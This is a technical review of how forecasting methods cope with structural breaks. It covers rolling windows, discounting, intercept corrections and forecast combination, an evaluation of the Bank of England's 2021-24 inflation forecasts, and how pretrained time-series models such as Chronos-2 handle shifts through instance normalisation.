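Eklund and colleagues compared these rules with monitoring, in which the forecaster waits for an alarm before changing the model. One set of 500 simulations used a series without persistence whose mean shifted once from 0, after about 110 observations. Each method made one-step forecasts over the last 50 of 150 periods. The table gives each method's root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression fitted to all the data, so values below 1 are improvements on the autoregression. Fast discounting averages three forecasts, with λ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

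| Method | No shift | Mean moves to 0.4 | Mean moves to 0.8 | Mean moves to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window, 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rolling window, 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Slow discounting, λ = 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Fast discounting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

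Monitoring never raised the error but reduced it only slightly, even after the largest shift. Averaging over windows raised the error by 1% when nothing changed and cut it by 21% after the largest shift.

If breaks recur, the best rule depends on how each new mean relates to the old ones. In one experiment, each break added a random step to the current mean, so the series drifted away from its starting level, and fast discounting was usually best. With a break every two periods on average and the largest steps, it cut the error by 87%, compared with 54% for averaging over windows. In other experiments, each break replaced the constant or the persistence of an autoregression with a new value from a fixed range around zero, so old values were still a rough guide to new ones. Fast discounting was never the best method in those experiments.

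Eklund and colleagues also applied the methods to 94 British and 97 American quarterly series, after transforming them to make them stationary. The figures are the same kind of ratio, averaged over the series.

| Forecast period | Monitoring | Rolling window, 40 quarters | Average over windows | Slow discounting | Fast discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 1.054 |
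| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 1.029 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 | 1.221 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 1.145 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 1.307 |

A statistical test detected one or more breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones, which fits the larger gains for the British series. In the earliest American period, every method did worse on average than the model fitted to all the data. Averaging over windows was significantly worse than that model for 12 of the 97 series and significantly better for none.

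Average ratios also hide bad results for individual series. In one case, fast discounting had almost 16 times the error of the full-sample model. For British series in the 1990s, the worst ratio was 1.05 for monitoring, 1.27 for averaging over windows and 1.53 for the 40-quarter rolling window. Eklund and colleagues therefore see a case for monitoring if the forecaster mainly wants to avoid very large errors.

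The data end in the third quarter of 2008, so they miss most of the financial crisis. They are also revised figures that a forecaster would not have had at the time. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions, though. Eklund and colleagues cite work by Pesaran and Pick, who found that averaging over windows beat a single window in almost all cases. For small models of the American economy, Clark and McCracken found that averaging across models was among the best methods, while fixed rolling windows and discounting were among the worst.

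### Correcting the forecast instead of the model

A forecaster can also keep the old coefficients and correct the forecasts. In the earlier autoregression with persistence 0.5, whose mean moved from 2 to 6, the old model's average errors in the first three periods after the break were 2, 2 and 2, and the naive forecast's were 2, 1 and 0.5. An intercept correction, which adds the old model's last error to its next forecast, gives average errors of 2, 0 and 0.

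For one-step forecasts, this correction is identical to differencing the model. The old model forecasts 1 + 0.5 × y(t − 1), and its last error was y(t − 1) − 1 − 0.5 × y(t − 2). Adding the two gives:

forecast = y(t − 1) + 0.5 × (y(t − 1) − y(t − 2))

The constant, which contained the outdated mean, has cancelled out. The forecast now starts from the latest value and adds half of the latest change.

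But the last error also contains a random shock, which the correction carries into the next forecast. The forecast error is the difference between two independent shocks, so its variance is 2v, where v is the noise variance. The naive forecast's error variance is 2v/(1 + r), which is 1.33v for r = 0.5 and only 1.05v for r = 0.9. For a very persistent series, the naive forecast therefore protects against a break while adding little error. The table gives the expected squared errors with v = 1.

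| Periods after the shift | Old model | Naive forecast | Intercept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Long after | 5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| No shift | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

The intercept correction beats the naive forecast in only one period, while the series is still moving quickly towards its new mean. After that, the correction's extra noise outweighs the naive forecast's remaining bias. Once the series has settled, the correction improves on the old model only if the shift exceeds 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise.

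The forecaster can reduce the noise by adding the average of the last k errors instead of just the last one. The variance then falls to (1 + 1/k) × v, or 1.25v for k = 4, but the correction takes k periods to remove the whole bias. She faces the same choice as with a rolling window, but here it affects only the constant, and she can estimate the other coefficients from the full history.

Corrections also magnify measurement errors. If the latest figure is off by 1, the old model's next forecast moves by 0.5, the naive forecast by 1, and the forecast with an intercept correction by 1.5.

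### A controlled test of recovery

The stress test in *SynForecast* (November 2026) also measured how much a level shift reduces the accuracy of 18-month forecasts from the seasonal naive method, the exponential smoothing method AutoETS and the neural network NHITS. The researchers generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations, then regenerated them from the same random numbers with the shift added, so that nothing else differed. They repeated this five times.

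They measured the mean absolute scaled error, which is the MAE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's average error on the training data. Without a shift, NHITS scored 0.716, AutoETS 0.807 and the seasonal naive forecast 1.012. The table shows the increase caused by the shift.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
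| 36 months before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 months after | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |

The results for the seasonal naive forecast follow from the way it repeats the last 12 months of data. Six months after a shift, half of those months come from before the shift. An 18-month forecast uses these six old months twice, so 12 of its 18 values are at the wrong level. One month after a shift, 17 of the 18 are wrong.

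Of the three, only AutoETS recovers within six months of a shift. Its total error is then 0.96, compared with more than 2.1 for NHITS and the seasonal naive forecast. A shift six years earlier still raises its error slightly, perhaps because fitting the jump makes it react more strongly to every later observation. NHITS, which uses only the latest 18 months, has the smallest total error after older shifts. When the shift came exactly 18 months before the forecast origin, its effect on NHITS varied widely across the five repetitions.

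With only one new observation, all three do badly. A single unusual month could be a shift or a random shock, and a method that treated every such month as a shift would perform poorly in normal times.

The researchers work at Nixtla, which develops the software they tested, but this result does not favour the neural network. The main limits are that the series are simulated and that the test uses only one large size of shift.

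### Combining different models

A forecaster can average an old model and a fast-recovering one instead of choosing between them. In the autoregression with v = 1, an equal-weight average of the old model and the naive forecast does best after moderate shifts. The table gives the expected squared errors once the series has settled at its new mean.

| Shift in the mean | Old model | Naive forecast | Equal-weight average |
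|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.33 | 2.08 |

The average raises error by 8% if nothing has changed, but has less than half the old model's error after the large shift. It is more accurate than either of its components for shifts between about 0.7 and 2.

Equal weights are hard to beat in practice, even though weights based on each model's past errors should do better in principle. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Part of the explanation is that the possible gain is often small. If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights give a combined variance of 0.600 and equal weights give 0.625. Errors in estimating the weights can easily cancel this gain.

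Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the right method also depends on the goal. Sometimes one forecast is about as good as possible, and the forecaster only needs to identify it. In other cases each forecast contains different information, and a combination can beat them all. Finding the best combination takes more data than finding the best single forecast. With six forecasts and 100 periods, the theoretical error added by estimation is about ten times larger for the best combination, ignoring unknown constants.

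They then tested the methods under breaks. In their simulation, a series followed an autoregression with four lags for 50 periods, one with two lags for the next 50 and one with a single lag for the last 50. The forecaster combined six autoregressions, using three ways of estimating the weights:

- Linear regression of the outcome on the forecasts, which tries to find the best combination.
- The Bates–Granger method, which gives more weight to forecasts with smaller past errors and ignores the correlations between them.
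- AFTER, an algorithm that aims to match the best single forecast.

The table gives the average squared error of each method relative to equal weights.

| Data used to set the weights | Regression | Bates–Granger | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past forecasts | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| Last 40 periods | 1.060 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Last 20 periods | 1.64 | 0.980 | 0.952 |

Equal weights beat all three methods when those methods calculated their weights from the whole history, because a model's accuracy before a break is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. When they used only the last 20 periods, Bates–Granger and AFTER beat equal weights, but regression did much worse because it had to estimate too many coefficients from 20 observations. Choosing a window for the weights therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing one for a mean.

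The size of these gains may not carry over to real data, because Qian and colleagues drew every coefficient at random between 0 and 1. Four such coefficients almost always add up to more than 1, which makes the series grow explosively, and few real series do that.

How well equal weights perform also depends on the quality of the candidate forecasts. When Qian and colleagues added a useless or redundant forecast to a pool of two, the equal-weight average got worse and AFTER hardly changed. In another simulation, they ranked 20 models and combined only those above a cutoff. AFTER's squared error was within 1% of the equal-weight error when they combined the top 10%, but about 5% lower when they combined the top 80%. Equal weights may therefore owe much of their reputation to studies in which experts had already removed the poor forecasts. Qian and colleagues suggest treating the equal-weight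 average as one more candidate and using AFTER to choose among the combinations.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the forecasts share. If each of 59 forecasters makes an error with a shared part of variance 1 and an independent part of variance 1, the average forecast has an error variance of 1.02. A location shift that nobody foresaw produces this kind of shared error.

Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, tried to handle both shared errors and breaks in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They separated the errors forecasters share from their individual errors, then estimated which individual errors move together, setting most of these links to zero. They needed this simplification because 59 forecasters have 1,770 variances and covariances, while the estimation windows contained only 20 to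 50 quarters. A version of the method that didn't set links to zero was among the worst performers.

Their method also allows the weights to change after a break. It reduces the influence of earlier data by an estimated factor instead of discarding the data. For forecasts of euro-area growth and inflation two quarters ahead, this version was always among the methods that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. Both series had strong breaks around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The version with constant weights did better for unemployment, which had no strong breaks. Equal weights were also among the best methods for unemployment with a 40-quarter window.

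Lee and Seregina argue that their method is bound to beat one that uses only data from after the break, since tuning could have led to that option. This is guaranteed only on the data used for tuning, and a later break could reverse the result. They also dropped forecasters who had missed more than 45% of the surveys and filled the remaining gaps with estimates. A forecaster working at the time could not have known who would later drop out, so the gains in real use may be smaller than those reported.

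## Could the Bank of England have forecast the 2021-24 inflation better?

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK consumer price inflation would peak at 4.0% late that year and return gradually to the 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the August 2021 forecast for that quarter. Over the three years to March 2024 prices rose by 21.6%, about as much as they would have risen in ten years at the target rate, according to The Irish Times' *What we must still learn about the great inflation disaster* (2024).

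### How the Bank makes its forecasts

The Bank publishes forecasts four times a year, covering the next three years. For roughly the first two quarters, staff use statistical models that extrapolate recent data, updating them as new figures arrive. For later quarters, they use COMPASS, the DSGE model introduced earlier, and more specialised models. Staff and the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates, then adjust the results using their judgement.

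These conditional forecasts use the market path for interest rates and take wholesale energy prices and the exchange rate mainly from financial markets. They also assume that the government will carry out its announced tax and spending plans.

### The case that most of the error was unavoidable

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, which accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point forecast error. Wholesale gas prices rose by over 600% during 2021 and 2022. By the third quarter of 2022, the price path the Bank had taken from the markets was 77% below the actual price.

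The prices of other countries' exports also rose unexpectedly. Their usual effect on UK prices explains almost 1 more point, and staff attribute a further 2 points to UK prices following them faster and more fully than usual. Interest rates held inflation down, because the Bank raised its rate by 5.15 points when markets had expected a rise of 0.45.

This breakdown is better at explaining the inflation than at showing what the Bank could have forecast. The energy estimate comes from a version of COMPASS that staff improved after the episode, so a forecaster in 2021 would not have had that model even if they had known the gas prices. Staff also worked out the extra 2 points afterwards, from the components of the price index. Those points reflect a change in how UK prices respond to foreign ones, rather than just an unlucky assumption.

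Even so, the Bank's critics agree that outside shocks caused most of the surge. *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025) cites an estimate that import prices, energy shortages and energy price rises explain about three quarters of the peak in CPIH inflation, which was over 9%. CPIH is a price index that includes homeowners' housing costs.

Other central banks also made large forecasting errors. In December 2021 the European Central Bank forecast euro-area inflation of 3.2% for the end of 2022, but the outcome was 9.2%, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*. The Bank of England commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he compared the Bank with six other central banks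 and found that their accuracy had worsened to a similar degree. He concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable".

Comparing the Bank's forecasts with those of other central banks cannot show whether a common shock or a common weakness in method caused the errors. Bernanke allowed for a common weakness, writing that if poor methods contributed, the fault lay with central banks in general.

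### Comparisons with simpler forecasts

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compares the Bank's inflation forecasts with the naive forecast and with an autoregression re-estimated each quarter on the latest 60 quarters. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Bank, 2014–18 | Bank, 2019–23 | Naive forecast, 2019–23 | Autoregression, 2019–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
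| 1 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's errors in forecasts a year or more ahead roughly tripled, but it still beat the naive forecast at every horizon and the autoregression up to a year ahead. Each period contains only 20 quarters, so the strength of this result depends on the scoring rule. The Bank's lead over the naive forecast in 2019–23 is statistically significant at all horizons when measured by absolute errors, but other scoring rules give less clear results.

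Coroneo also compared the Bank's forecasts with those of about 30 professional forecasters whom the UK Treasury surveys, and found almost no significant difference in accuracy. She notes that these forecasters may have made the same assumption about interest rates as the Bank.

The naive forecast usually recovers quickly after a shift in the mean, but this shift did not last. Inflation rose for about a year and a half and then fell, so the latest value was too low a forecast on the way up and too high on the way down. At four quarters ahead, the naive forecast was at worst 8.6 points too low and 5.8 points too high, compared with 7.4 and 2.8 points for the Bank's forecast. The Bank's longer forecasts stayed close to the 2% target, which made their errors larger in 2022 and smaller in 2023.

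Bank staff ran a similar comparison for 2015–25, testing the Bank's forecasts against an autoregression, a VAR, COMPASS without human judgement, and the average of outside forecasters. One year ahead, the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the autoregression's inflation forecasts was 20% larger than the Bank's, and the VAR's was 10% larger. Two and three years ahead, both were about equal to the Bank's. Staff concluded that no alternative would have outperformed the Bank over the decade. COMPASS without human judgement had an RMSE about 10% lower than the Bank's two and three years ahead, but this was the version that staff had improved with knowledge of the episode.

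None of the three models in this test adapts quickly to a break. Staff estimated each on an expanding window, starting in 1997 for the autoregression and the VAR and in 1987 for COMPASS. By mid-2022 the autoregression had about 100 quarters of data, nearly all from years of low inflation. Its estimation method also gives extreme observations less weight, which slows its response further.

The two-year forecasts for 2022–25 from the autoregression and the Bank were both too low by an average of 3.9 points. The test therefore shows that the Bank did no worse than models with the same weakness. Staff did not test a short estimation window, a model in differences or an intercept correction. Coroneo's naive forecast, the only fast-adapting rule in either study, was less accurate than the Bank's forecast.

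### Finding a new trend from two errors

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks caused part of the failure, but argue that slow reactions also contributed. They write that a run of one-step forecast errors, growing and all of the same sign, was enough to estimate a new trend, and that using it would have produced substantially more accurate forecasts than the Bank's.

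They explain the procedure in a companion article, *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026):

1. Fit a trend to the logarithm of the monthly CPIH, allowing for past breaks in the trend. They found ten breaks between 2010 and early 2021, the last of which left prices rising by 0.85% a year.
2. Forecast the next month. If the error is significant, add a correction for that month only. Unlike an ordinary intercept correction, this one leaves the next forecast on the old trend.
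3. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, replace the corrections with a new trend. This can be a straight line or a "log-linear" curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. Keep the one that makes the corrections unnecessary.
4. Forecast from the new trend until the next large error.

Keeping the old trend for a month helps the forecaster tell different causes apart. The table shows the errors each cause would produce without noise, in percent of the price level.

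| Cause | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual or mismeasured month | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A single jump in the price level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prices rising 0.5 points a month faster | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Only the last row shows a trend break. The break is also a location shift in monthly inflation, so an uncorrected model's forecasts keep falling further behind.

Castle and colleagues applied the procedure month by month from March 2021 and found four breaks.

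| Months with large errors | New trend | Months forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Log-linear | To September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | Straight line, backdated to August 2021 | To March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | Log-linear | To September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Log-linear | April to August 2024 | 0.43% |

They count seven large errors in three years, while the uncorrected trend failed for long runs. The forecasts made in spring 2022 followed annual inflation through its peak and its first eight monthly falls. They acknowledge that part of this fall was arithmetic, because each month was compared with the same month a year earlier, when prices had already risen sharply.

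### How much the procedure owes to hindsight

The errors in the table are much smaller than the Bank's, but the two are not comparable because Castle and colleagues stop each set of forecasts at the next break. A forecaster in 2021 could not have known when to stop, and the Bank's error figures include every forecast that ran through a break.

Their published coefficients show what the procedure would have forecast for the peak. The trend available in August 2021 gives CPIH inflation of less than 2% over the year to late 2022, below the 2.6% that the Bank was forecasting for consumer prices. The trend available in November 2021 gives about 5%, compared with the Bank's forecast that month of 3.4% for the end of 2022 and actual CPIH inflation of 9.2%. The procedure would therefore not have helped in the summer of 2021 and would have removed only part of the error that autumn. Its best forecasts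 came after April 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine and energy prices had jumped.

Those later forecasts depended heavily on the shape of the new trend, which is hard to infer from two observations. Suppose that prices are 1.2% above the old trend after one month and 1.9% above it after two. A log-linear curve fits both points. A straight line rising by 1% a month misses them by 0.2 and 0.1 points, which is within the model's normal monthly error. After 17 months, prices would be 5% above the old trend on the curve and 17% above it on the line.

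In spring 2022 the evidence for a new trend was also weaker than the procedure's logic requires. The corrections for April and May had almost identical t-values, 7.9 and 8.0, so the second error was hardly larger than the first. That looks more like a jump in the price level than a trend break. The log-linear curve may have worked well because it flattens quickly and can approximate a jump.

The authors also treated the breaks differently. They moved the start of the second break back to August 2021 after looking at a plot, and accepted the last new trend after one large error because the approach had already succeeded. They describe their forecasts as made after the event. The clearest exception is their forecasts for April to August 2024, because the data for those months arrived after they had finished an earlier paper. Those forecasts held up, though they were generally a little too low,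 and inflation was calm by then. Doornik and Hendry also earn money from the software they used to find the earlier breaks.

The MPC would have found it difficult to use a forecast of falling inflation. The procedure predicted the fall before most of the interest rate rises that were meant to cause it, and it does not include interest rates. In their 2025 working paper, Castle and colleagues offer several interpretations, including that the rises had little effect, or that they happened to slow inflation in line with the forecast. If the MPC had trusted the forecast and left rates low, inflation might have been different.

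### What false alarms would have cost

In simulations with no break, Castle and colleagues found that adding a new straight-line trend made forecasts worse. The loss, which they describe as small, was largest after one observation and remained after four.

The loss on an individual forecast could be larger. The model's normal monthly error has a standard deviation of about 0.2%, so an error of 0.52% is just significant at the 1% level. If this error is only noise and the forecaster fits a log-linear trend to it, her inflation forecast for a year ahead will be about 1.5 points too high. If she fits a straight line instead, it will be about 6 points too high. The next month's data would probably reveal the mistake, but a central bank that publishes forecasts quarterly might already have released this one.

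Waiting for a second error greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm. If monthly errors were independent, one would be significant at the 1% level by chance about every eight years, and two in a row with the same sign would almost never occur by chance. But the paper's tests found significant correlation between successive errors, which makes such pairs more common. The paper doesn't report running the procedure month by month over 2010–20, when inflation was mostly low. Doing so would have shown how often it raised false alarms.

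The Bank still has good reason to add the procedure to the models it already uses. In a statement from INET Oxford, an economics institute, Castle says that the Bank could usefully do so, and that the forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each shift. The claim in the title of Castle, Doornik and Hendry's 2025 column, *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, is harder to defend, because no version of the procedure could have forecast the peak from mid-2021.

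### The forecasts after the peak

The Bank's defence is weakest for the period after 2022. Its staff write that medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were then "repeatedly too low". Two-year-ahead forecasts published from August 2021 were on average nearly 2 percentage points too low for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Energy prices cannot explain this. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices later fell by more than the Bank had assumed, which should have left inflation below the forecast.

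Bank of England staff mainly blame second-round effects, in which higher prices raise people's expectations of inflation, then their wages, and then prices again. In one model, these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Staff also think that workers and firms may have made more lasting changes to how they set wages and prices. Repeated errors in one direction are consistent with a location shift, but the evidence is thin because the Bank had only five three-year forecasts from this period to evaluate, and the periods they cover overlap.

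A model that allowed for a wage-price spiral might not have done better. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, Hendry and John Muellbauer criticise the Bank for relying on models that return to an old equilibrium. Their model of wages and prices captured the 2022 surge but overpredicted inflation in 2023, when they assumed that 80% of inflation would pass through to wages and only 60% did. They estimate that using 60% would have lowered the forecast by about 2 percentage points.

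The Bank's use of new data and judgement also made a shift harder to notice. In Coroneo's data for 2019–23, the Bank's average signed error was only 0.14 points one quarter ahead, compared with 1.36 points at four quarters and 2.21 at eight. New data and judgement kept the short forecasts close to the truth, so their errors showed little of the one-sided pattern that the trend-break procedure uses to detect a shift. The Bank could measure the larger eight-quarter errors only two years after making each forecast.

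Bernanke similarly warned that small changes from one forecast to the next, combined with ad hoc judgements, can hide structural change, and he recommended that staff regularly examine large errors and their causes. Castle and colleagues suggest publishing the corrected forecast but also recording the uncorrected one, because its errors would show when the underlying model had stopped working.

The Bank has since changed several parts of its process. From November 2022 it went back to using market prices for its energy assumption, after an August forecast that assumed energy would stay expensive. It has improved how COMPASS handles energy and built a new model of global export prices. In the tools it uses to compare policies, it now assumes that interest rates affect the economy faster. Staff review the economy's capacity more than once a year and present the MPC with more alternative scenarios.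 They have also published the code and data for evaluating the forecasts, so outsiders can add a fast-adapting benchmark. None of these changes makes the medium-term forecast adjust automatically after a break, so it still depends on staff and the MPC recognising one.

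## Do neural and pretrained forecasters adapt to change on their own?

A pretrained forecaster calculates each forecast from the latest values of a series. Its forecasts can therefore move to a new level even if no one has noticed a break, unlike the Bank of England's medium-term forecasts. This works reliably for changes of level or scale that have lasted long enough to fill the model's input, but it often fails when the change is recent or alters the pattern of the series.

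### How a pretrained forecaster works

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes zero-shot forecasting as applying a pretrained model to the history of a new series without re-estimating any parameters. Amazon's Chronos-2 works this way. It has 120 million parameters, which stay fixed after training, and accepts up to 8,192 past values, according to Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*. An earlier technical report of the same name, by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), sets out how the model makes a forecast:

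1. It subtracts the mean of the history from every value and divides by the history's standard deviation. It then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that hardly changes values near zero but compresses extreme ones.
2. It cuts the result into short blocks, called patches, and turns each patch into a long list of numbers.
3. It passes the patches through a transformer, a neural network that repeatedly updates each patch's numbers using a weighted average of the other patches' numbers. This operation is called attention. The weights depend on the patches, so a different history produces different weights.
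4. It outputs 21 quantiles for each future period, from 0.01 to 0.99, and reverses the scaling.

Google's TimesFM 2.5 also splits the history into patches. It uses only the series' own past and forecasts one patch at a time. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced a successor that also uses related series and forecasts the whole horizon at once, but most independent tests still cover version 2.5.

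Attention can give old patches little weight, so the forecaster does not have to choose an estimation window. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the benefit on trending financial data. Lengthening the input from 25 to 509 values slightly reduced the five-step forecast error of TiRex, a pretrained model, from 1.40% to 1.26%. The error of a rule that forecasts a constant mean rose from 2.50% to 14.83%, because the longer average included more outdated values.

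Pretrained models also do well on average. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast was 5.2 percentage points larger than that of the next-best pretrained model. These averages do not show how well a model performs after conditions change.

### Instance normalisation

The scaling in steps 1 and 4 is a form of instance normalisation, which rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses the scaling on the output. Kim and colleagues popularised the method for forecasting in 2022, and *NoRIN* (2026) calls it nearly universal in modern forecasting networks. The older practice was to scale all data by one mean and standard deviation from the training data. Those values go out of date after a location shift, as does the fixed mean of an autoregression.

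Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that an instance-normalised forecast follows any change of level or scale exactly. Let x be the input window, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, which must not be zero. Let g stand for everything the network does to the standardised window. The forecast is:

f(x) = s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add any number b. The proof that f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b has three steps:

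1. The new mean is a × m(x) + b. The new standard deviation is a × s(x), because adding a constant does not change the spread.
2. The new standardised window is (ax + b − a × m(x) − b) / (a × s(x)), which simplifies to (x − m(x)) / s(x). The network therefore receives the same input as before and returns the same output.
3. Reversing the scaling gives a × s(x) × g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a × m(x) + b, which is a × f(x) + b.

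Chronos-2 applies its inverse hyperbolic sine after standardisation, so the transform is part of g and does not affect the proof. Bishi and colleagues also tested the released software. Doubling the values in a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to them changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to the limited precision of the model's arithmetic. TimesFM 2.5 uses running means and standard deviations, patch by patch, and matched the formula almost perfectly.

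In the earlier worked example, the mean of an autoregression moved from 2 to 6, and the old model's errors averaged 2 until someone changed it. By contrast, if every value in an instance-normalised model's input window rises by 4, its forecasts also rise by 4. Its errors therefore don't change if the outcomes rise by 4 too. If the whole series doubles, the errors also double, but they stay the same relative to the size of the series.

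### Shifts inside the window and changed patterns

The proof applies only if the change affects the whole window. Suppose the window contains 512 values with a noise standard deviation of 1. The first 480 vary around 2 and the last 32 around 6. The window's mean is 2.25 and its standard deviation is about 1.39. The jump remains after scaling, with the old level at −0.18 and the new one at 2.69. If the network outputs zero, the forecast is 2.25. To forecast 6, it must output 2.69, and whether it does depends on its training. In the *SynForecast* test, for example, the neural network NHITS lost much of its accuracy when a shift fell within its 18-month input.

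Instance normalisation also doesn't correct for concept drift, which Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) call conditional shift in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*. It doesn't remove changes in the shape of the distribution either, such as a change from symmetric to skewed.

Removing the level can discard useful information. Suppose a road can carry at most 500 vehicles every 15 minutes. A rise from 100 to 200 vehicles can continue, but a rise from 400 to 500 cannot. The two windows differ only by a constant 300, so an instance-normalised model that uses only these values forecasts the same change for both.

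Berthelier and colleagues measured this trade-off by training the PatchTST network with different kinds of scaling and testing it on new dates and new users or sensors. The table gives mean squared errors for 24-step forecasts from 168 past values.

| Data | One scale from the training data | Instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 23.55 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.27 |

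The traffic series already had similar levels across sensors and dates, so the normalisation had little to correct. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this is why it performed worse.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether pretrained models continue a pattern of recurring regimes. Their simulated series had very little noise and alternated between rising and falling by 1 per step, switching after a fixed number of steps. Each model received 200 values and forecast the next 200. Chronos-2 failed to continue the pattern when each phase lasted 50 steps or more, and TimesFM 2.5 failed when each lasted 25 or more. At 50 steps the input contains only four phases, and Jander and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the long phases or the few visible switches caused the failure.

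They also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the autocorrelation of a noisy series with that of each model's forecasts. Even a perfect forecast of an autoregression moves smoothly towards the mean, as in 3, 2.5, 2.25, so neighbouring values are more alike in the forecast than in the series.

### A test on road traffic

If forecasters could measure how harmful a distribution shift is from the data alone, they would know when to distrust a model. Bishi and colleagues tested whether this is possible with Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on three California traffic datasets, with a total of 1,248 sensors and about 49 million observations. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds recorded every five minutes, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts recorded every 15 minutes. The researchers froze each model's parameters and had it forecast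 the next 12 steps from a sensor's last 512 values.

They compared errors on weekdays with weekends, in peak hours with off-peak hours, and at one set of sensors with those in a different area. They measured severity mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two equally large sets of readings, this is the average gap between paired readings after each set is sorted from smallest to largest. The table gives the distance in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for the third, so it is comparable only within a dataset. The last two columns give the change in MAE.

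| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
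| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The size of the distance did not match how much each shift harmed the forecasts. In every dataset, the off-peak shift had the largest distance, but errors fell under that shift. In LargeST-SD, the weekend shift had the smallest distance but raised Chronos-2's error by 29%. Two other measures, the difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions), did no better.

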